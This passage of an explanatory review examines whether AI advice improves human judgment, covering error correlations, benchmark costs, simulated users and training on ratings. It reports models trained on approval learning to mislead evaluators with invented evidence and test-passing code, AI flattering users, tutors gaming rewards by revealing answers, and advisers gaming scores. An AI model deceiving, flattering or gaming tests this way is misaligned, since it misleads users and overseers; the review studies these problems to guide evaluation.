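More time and better sources should make it easier to catch an AI's mistakes. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) tested this in two experiments with AI models that are now very old. In the first, 192 people each answered four two-choice questions on medicine, law and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. They answered alone, questioned GPT-3.5 for as long as they liked, and then answered again. They knew that GPT-3.5 was right most of the time, and its direct answers were right on three of each person's four questions.

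Talking to the AI raised people's accuracy from 55 to 71 percent, but adopting its direct answers would have given 75 percent. Half the participants first read AI-written arguments for both options. This did not significantly improve their overall accuracy, although an exploratory analysis found that they did better on questions the AI got wrong.

In the second experiment, 106 freelancers answered 48 questions each. They saw GPT-4's answer to a question and then spent about 20 minutes researching it online. Half also received a list, written by GPT-4, of points to look up. Those with the list were right 73 percent of the time, those without it 74 percent, and GPT-4 alone 75 percent. A separate group of ten people did the research without seeing an AI answer and were right 73 percent of the time. That group was small and not randomly assigned, but its result suggests that people who had both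 GPT-4's answer and their own research did no better than they would have with either one alone.

People were more confident in GPT-4's answer after their research than before it, even when the answer was wrong. This also happened among participants who earned $15 for each right answer. Recchia and colleagues attribute it to confirmation bias, the tendency to seek and favor evidence for what one already believes. Another possible explanation is that a wrong answer can contain many true statements, so someone who checks a few of them and finds them correct has some reason to trust the answer more.

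These results conflict with a 2022 study by Samuel Bowman and colleagues, in which people with an AI model did better than either people or the model alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalyzed its data on factual exam questions and found that people who ended up right had sent fewer messages on average (4.5) than those who ended up wrong (5.6). Recchia and colleagues think people may have answered the questions they knew and deferred to the AI on the rest. That strategy requires no skill in judging the AI's arguments, and it stops helping once the AI knows everything the person knows.

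The reanalysis is only suggestive, because people may have sent more messages when a question was hard. It found no such pattern on reading comprehension questions, where people using the model had also done better than the model alone.

### What an AI hasn't been told

A better model may have more information about surgery or contract law, but it still won't have what a patient said at home or what a manager meant by a vague instruction unless someone provides it. These studies hardly tested such private knowledge, because the raters were strangers who had much the same material as the AI.

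One of Shi and colleagues' items shows why human judgment can matter. A user had asked whether music can have harmful effects on hormones, and one reply ended by asking whether the effects resembled what the user had seen in a movie. Claude considered that question out of place "without prior context." Both AI models preferred the other reply, but the user preferred the one that mentioned the movie. The dataset left out the earlier conversation, in which the user may well have brought up the movie.

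This is a good reason to consult people who know the situation, but they don't necessarily have to make the decision. They could give the AI the missing facts and let it answer again. That might work better in some cases, since participants in the earlier hiring experiment used their private information less after they saw the AI's reasoning.

People also have values and preferences that an AI can only infer. Xu and colleagues argue that judging whether an AI's behavior fits human intentions requires human input, particularly in unfamiliar situations. When the question is what someone wants, their considered answer helps determine the right answer, so a more accurate AI doesn't remove the need to ask them.

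Other people don't have the same authority. On 412 of Shi and colleagues' test items, the task was to predict which of two replies a user had preferred. Human committees were right 46.1 percent of the time and Sonnet 53.4 percent, and neither was clearly better than guessing. The missing context probably made the task harder for both. Still, the appeal to values supports helping people reason about their own decisions more than it supports having strangers check an AI's work.

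### Errors that AI models share

A second AI used in place of a human checker may make the same mistakes as the first. In Shi and colleagues' data, the correlation between human and AI errors was 0.41, while the correlation between Sonnet's and Gemini's errors was 0.60. Always choosing the better of two answers would give 74.9 percent accuracy with the two models, and 78 to 79 percent with either model and a human committee. Unaided committees were less accurate than Gemini overall, but they corrected more of Sonnet's errors than Gemini did on seven of the eight datasets.

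Other studies find that models share many errors. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.83 between small models' errors on estimation questions, or about 0.65 with methods that give extreme cases less influence. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models tended to have more similar errors. If that continues, adding another AI checker may help less as models improve.

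However, people and GPT-5 made very similar errors on the forecasting questions that Byun and Wilder studied. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* cites correlations of only 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters, but those figures compare people with each other, not with an AI. Anyone relying on people to catch an AI's mistakes therefore has to measure how much their errors overlap with the AI's on the task in question.

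Collecting people's judgments before they see the AI's answer may help keep their errors different from the AI's. Shi and colleagues recommend testing this, along with showing people evidence but no verdict, on answers the AI gets wrong with high confidence. A system that sends people only the cases where the AI is unsure would never show them those answers.

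## Whether human improvement can serve as a benchmark or a training target

Developers could use a measure of human improvement as a benchmark to compare finished AI systems, or as a training target to shape a system during development. A measure that works as a benchmark may be far too slow for training, because training usually requires scores for thousands of separate responses, while a benchmark requires one good measurement per system.

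### What one test takes

A test of how well people later perform without the AI needs a control group that practices without it and, ideally, a delay before the final questions. Testing each new model also requires new participants, because the earlier ones have already practiced.

The number of people depends on how small a change the tester wants to detect. Suppose people would get 60 percent right without ever using the AI, and the tester is looking for a change of 5 points in either direction. With two groups of equal size, the standard formula is

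people per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × variance of scores ÷ difference²

The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5 percent, and the 0.84 gives an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference of this size. Assume that each person answers 20 questions and that people's true abilities have a standard deviation of 15 points. Luck on 20 questions widens the spread of scores to about 18.3 points, so each group needs

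2 × 7.85 × 18.3² ÷ 5² ≈ 210 people

Two groups of 210 make 420 people in total, or about 525 recruits if a fifth of them don't return for a delayed test. A 20-question test at the start would cut each group to about 115 people, provided people's relative abilities stay the same. Making the final test longer helps less. Even with unlimited questions, each group would need about 140 people, because people differ in ability. Two AI advisers may also differ by less than 5 points, and detecting a 2.5-point difference takes four times as many people.

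Paying members of the public is cheap. In the larger experiment in *Towards Optimizing Human-Centric Objectives in AI-Assisted Decision-Making With Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues, 2024), people recruited through a paid platform received $2.40 for a session that typically took 14 minutes. At that rate, two sessions for the 525 recruits would cost about $2,500. Specialists are much harder to find. The mammography study of automation bias had 27 radiologists, and a test of whether advice improves people's reasoning could need hundreds. If the test includes a delay of several months, a newer model may also replace the one being tested before the results arrive.

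### Simulated users

As a cheaper first check, Kroner Dale and colleagues plan to run DeliberationBench on language models that simulate users. They would recruit real participants only when the simulation gives an unusual result.

Simulated users can stand in for people in measuring human improvement only if they respond to advice as people do. *Can LLM User-Proxies Stand In for Humans in Reliance Measurement?* (Wang and Hu, 2026) checked this against an earlier experiment in which people saw the beginning of an AI's answer and chose whether to rely on it or look up the answer themselves. The experiment covered five subjects and three levels of expressed certainty, and on average people relied on the AI about half the time. The simulator that came closest to people's overall reliance missed it by an average of 22.5 percentage points.

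The simulator's estimates of how reliance differed between subjects were off by 8.3 points. A developer would have done better to assume no difference, which would have given an error of 4.6 points. Wang and Hu estimate that repeating the human study would have given an error of about 3.5 points. They used fairly old open models and had to reconstruct part of the original design, so newer simulators may do better.

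Simulated users can also make an AI look better than it is. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people. The simulators were too cooperative, rarely frustrated or ambiguous, and more positive in their feedback, so AI agents succeeded more often with them than with real users. Simulating a learner is harder still, because a language model that can already add fractions has to imitate someone who can't and who then learns at a human pace.

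Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026) explain in *This human study did not involve human subjects* why a simulator's good average accuracy isn't enough. If a simulator overstates learning by three points for every adviser, the ranking of advisers is still right. If it overstates learning by six points only for advisers that write long explanations, the ranking may be wrong. They cite a demonstration in which a model's labels were 90 percent accurate, but the 95 percent intervals calculated from them contained the true value only about 40 percent of the time.

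In a comparison with 156 published studies, language models reproduced up to 81 percent of the main effects, but they also produced significant results for up to 83 percent of the effects that had not been significant in people. A simulator that did this would be poor at identifying advisers that don't help.

To validate a simulator, a tester would therefore need to test several advisers in both a simulation and a human trial, and check whether the simulation predicts the differences between the advisers. The human results must not be in the simulator's training data, and the check should include advisers and tasks that were not used to tune it. *PRISM-X* (2026) used this paired design to study preferences. In one version, simulated users ranked conversations that real people had held with four models. In the other, the simulated users held their own conversations and then ranked those. Comparing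 both versions with the human rankings can help show whether a simulator's errors come from judging conversations or from holding them.

A safer use of simulation is to add it to a human study and correct for its errors:

corrected average = human average − λ × (simulated average for the same people − simulated average for a much larger group)

The tester chooses λ to make the estimate as precise as possible. If the simulator is useless, λ is close to zero and the estimate is close to the human average. So far, simulators have only slightly reduced the number of people needed. Hullman and colleagues describe a study that added 100,000 simulated decisions to 10,000 human ones. The combined data were at most as informative as 11,275 human decisions. The same gain would reduce the number of people needed per group from 210 to about 186.

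### What ratings measure

User ratings are the easiest signal to collect, because users supply them while they work. The earlier donation experiment shows how much ratings can diverge from effects on decisions. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, participants entered a real lottery for £97 and decided how much of the prize they would give to a malaria charity. Some discussed the decision with ChatGPT-5.5, some with another participant, and some with nobody.

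Participants rated the AI about 0.9 standard deviations higher than the human advisers for being rational, trustworthy and convincing. Average donations were £25.80 after talking to the AI, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 without advice, and the differences could be due to chance. The advice may still have had an effect, since by a rough calculation the results are compatible with the AI lowering donations by £10 or raising them by £1. There was no correct amount to give, so we can't tell from the experiment whether anyone decided better. But someone judging by the ratings would have expected the AI to affect donations much more than a person would, and the donations don't show this difference.

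Judging from the conversations, people may have been rating length and agreement. The AI wrote an average of 525 words, compared with 65 for the human advisers. It affirmed what the person was planning in 87 percent of conversations, while human advisers did so in 47 percent. People also rated advisers who seemed to agree with them as less manipulative, so an adviser could look more honest by agreeing more.

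Ratings may not reflect a settled preference. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) reports that when researchers secretly swapped a rater's preferred answer for the other one, the rater failed to notice 91 percent of the time.

### Training on approval

Developers have long trained language models on people's ratings, through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare or grade responses, a second model learns to predict their judgments, and the language model learns to produce responses that the second model scores highly. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether this training makes a model's answers correct or only makes them seem correct, in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*.

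Researchers trained models to answer questions about long stories and to write short programs. Evaluators had three minutes to judge each answer and ten to judge each program. On the programs, approval rose by 14.3 percentage points after training, while correctness barely changed. The share of wrong outputs that evaluators accepted rose by 24.1 points on the stories and 18.3 points on the programs. Evaluators' comments suggested that the trained models invented supporting evidence and wrote programs that passed the simple tests evaluators tended to run.

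Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll challenged this experiment after examining its code, in ICLR Blogposts' *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*. The training program had cut the stories so short that about 87 percent of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The model that assigned the rewards was not given the stories, so it could reward a persuasive argument but could not check it. When the critics supplied the full stories and used a newer model, training raised accuracy from 49 to 72 percent.

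The critics reran only one of the three training setups and did not repeat the tests with human evaluators. In a reply published in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, the original team defends the design, arguing that cutting long texts is common and that real evaluators often can't check a long source. The experiment still shows what can happen when neither the model nor its grader can find the right answer. It is weak evidence that ordinary training on ratings has effects this large, though the critics accept that such training creates an incentive to mislead.

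*Machine Bullshit* (2025) found a similar pattern. After RLHF, more than 80 percent of responses got the top satisfaction rating, but on a shopping task the model also produced more empty rhetoric, unverified claims and true but misleading statements. *RLHS* (2025) proposes collecting the rating after the evaluator has seen a simulated outcome of the user's decision. Someone who liked a recommendation might rate it lower after learning that the product lacked a feature they needed. This moves the training target closer to good decisions, but it still doesn't reward the model for improving people's ability to decide alone.

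### Training on what people learn

Buçinca and colleagues tried to train for that ability directly. Their participants chose the better of two sets of exercises for invented characters. For each question, a program picked one of four kinds of help: none, an explanation, a recommendation with an explanation, or help on request. It learned from the records of 142 people who had received the four kinds in random combinations. Its reward was

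reward = (1 − λ) × correct now + λ × correct later

"Correct now" is 1 if the person gets the current question right, and "correct later" is 1 if they get a later question on the same concept right without the AI. Setting λ to 0 trains the program for immediate accuracy, and setting it to 1 trains it for learning. The researchers trained separate versions for people with a high and a low need for cognition, which is how much someone enjoys effortful thinking.

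In the second experiment, with 964 people, both groups got more questions right with the program trained for accuracy than when help was random or always took the same form. Some groups also got more right than the AI alone. However, the program received data on whether the AI's recommendation was correct, which a real system wouldn't have, and it learned to withhold help when the AI was wrong.

Training programs to improve people's learning was much less successful. In the first experiment, with 316 people, those low in need for cognition learned more from the program trained for learning than from the one trained for accuracy (p = 0.02), but they learned no more than people who always got a recommendation and an explanation. In the second, the programs did not differ significantly in how much people learned. Buçinca and colleagues attribute this to a weak learning signal and to explanations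 that taught facts about exercise without showing how to weigh one goal against another.

The second experiment may also have been too small. It had about 80 people for each combination of program and personality group, and nine questions in the final test. Under the assumptions used above, an experiment of that size can reliably detect a difference of about 8 points, so it could easily have missed a 5-point benefit. Participants' impressions would not have revealed the benefit either. Those high in need for cognition felt they had learned more from the accuracy-trained program than from the learning-trained one, although their test results did not differ significantly.

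Researchers have begun to train language models as tutors using simulated students. *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving* (2025) has a tutor discuss a problem with a simulated student, then samples several final answers from the student and rewards the tutor for the share that are right. The student is tested on the same problem they discussed, so the tutor could score perfectly by giving away the solution. According to the paper, tutors can be expected to do this unless the reward also includes a grade for teaching quality. In one version, the tutor receives a fixed penalty if the conversation fails the teaching standard, however well the student does.

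*Training LLM-based Tutors to Improve Student Learning Outcomes in Dialogues* (2025) considers student outcomes only one turn ahead. For each tutor turn, the researchers collected several possible replies, predicted which would lead the student to answer correctly next, and had GPT-4o grade the teaching. They then trained a small model to prefer the better replies. This training raised the predicted share of correct next answers, but the paper leaves tests with real students to future work. Neither tutor was trained on how well real students solved new problems on their own.

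Research on physical skills has gone further in modeling how people improve. In *AI Coaching for Accelerating Human Skill Development with Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an AI coach blends the learner's control of a movement with an expert's, and trains on a model of how success and failure change the learner's skill. *Proximal State Nudging* (2026) steers people toward situations they can learn from while keeping their immediate performance high. Both methods need a good model of how people learn the task or a good estimate of which situations they can learn from. These may be harder to get for a conversation about money or health than for a driving maneuver.

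The conversation itself might provide a signal that is easier to collect. A developer could reward the kind of explanation that Li and colleagues linked to better Othello play afterwards. But that link is only a correlation, and a model trained this way might produce long explanations that users don't read.

### Scoring well without helping

Once developers compete on a measure, they have a reason to raise the score by any method that works, and training can produce such methods unintentionally. Four of these methods are easy to foresee.

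| How an adviser could score well | What would expose it |
|---|---|
| It withholds answers, so people simply practice alone | A control group that practices alone for the same time, and a separate score for performance with the adviser |
| It attracts able learners or drives weak ones away | Random assignment, and a count of everyone who drops out |
| It drills people on the test questions | A delayed test with new kinds of question that the developer hasn't seen |
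| It makes people more confident but no more accurate | A Brier score for people's stated probabilities, including on questions where the advice was wrong |

Suppose an hour of practicing alone raises people's scores from 60 to 66. An adviser that answers every request with "try it yourself" would also leave them at 66. It would appear to add six points if its users were compared with people who spent the hour on something else, but none if they were compared with people who practiced alone. A tutor that holds back an answer at the right moment could beat solitary practice, so using solitary practice as the comparison doesn't penalize good teaching.

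Dropouts can also make an adviser look better than it is. If 100 people would average 58, but the adviser frustrates the weakest 20, who average 30, into quitting, the remaining 80 average 65. The average rises seven points only because those 20 people left. Random assignment doesn't prevent this, because people drop out after they are assigned. The tester has to pay people to return, report how many left each group, and check whether the conclusion would still hold if those who left had done badly.

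Hidden questions also become less useful once developers see which advisers did well on them, because developers can then adjust their systems to fit. The tester therefore needs a steady supply of new questions. Even with new questions, a single combined score would let a developer make up for one failing with a gain elsewhere, such as slightly less accurate confidence with much better recall. Scoring the change in people's forecasts, including when the advice is wrong, addresses false confidence but not the other three problems.

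### Where nobody can check the answer

All these designs need questions with known answers. *AI for AI for Epistemics*, by the research organization Forethought, argues that this need will increasingly limit tools for better reasoning. As AI takes over more research and software development, anyone with enough computing power will be able to build such tools quickly, but it will be harder to know whether they are any good. AI became good at programming partly because it is easy to check whether code works, and forecasting has a similar advantage. It is much harder to check whether an explanation of a philosophical idea has made the idea clearer or only left the reader satisfied.

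Forethought thinks most tools can become fairly useful without solving this problem, because the underlying models already make sensible judgments. Making the tools excellent is harder. Human judges could supply the missing signal, but they become relatively more expensive as machines do the rest of the work. If developers reward whatever people find helpful, the tool may become very good at persuasion. Forethought calls the result "epistemic misalignment", meaning that a powerful tool steers people's thinking away from the truth without their noticing.

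This argument is about future systems, and Forethought offers no experiment showing how soon the limit will matter. The tutors that could earn a reward by giving away answers are a small example of the same problem, though the fault was easy to see in that case.

An earlier essay, Forethought's *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024), argues for benchmarks. A particular technique for improving AI reasoning may be obsolete within a couple of years, when larger models do the same thing without it. A good benchmark can motivate work for longer and show companies and governments what AI can do. The benchmarks the essay discusses mainly test the AI's own forecasts, but it also suggests testing whether people answer questions on a topic better or worse after talking to an AI about related matters. If people consistently did worse, the AI might be misleading them.

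The essay proposes preparing for questions that nobody can settle yet by practicing on ones that will be answered within a year. Researchers would learn which kinds of AI argument lead people to accurate forecasts, then apply those lessons to longer-range questions. They would also run trials in which a team deliberately makes the AI as subtly misleading as possible, to see whether people notice. If people can't tell they are being misled on questions about next year, they have little reason to trust their judgment on questions about the next 20 years.
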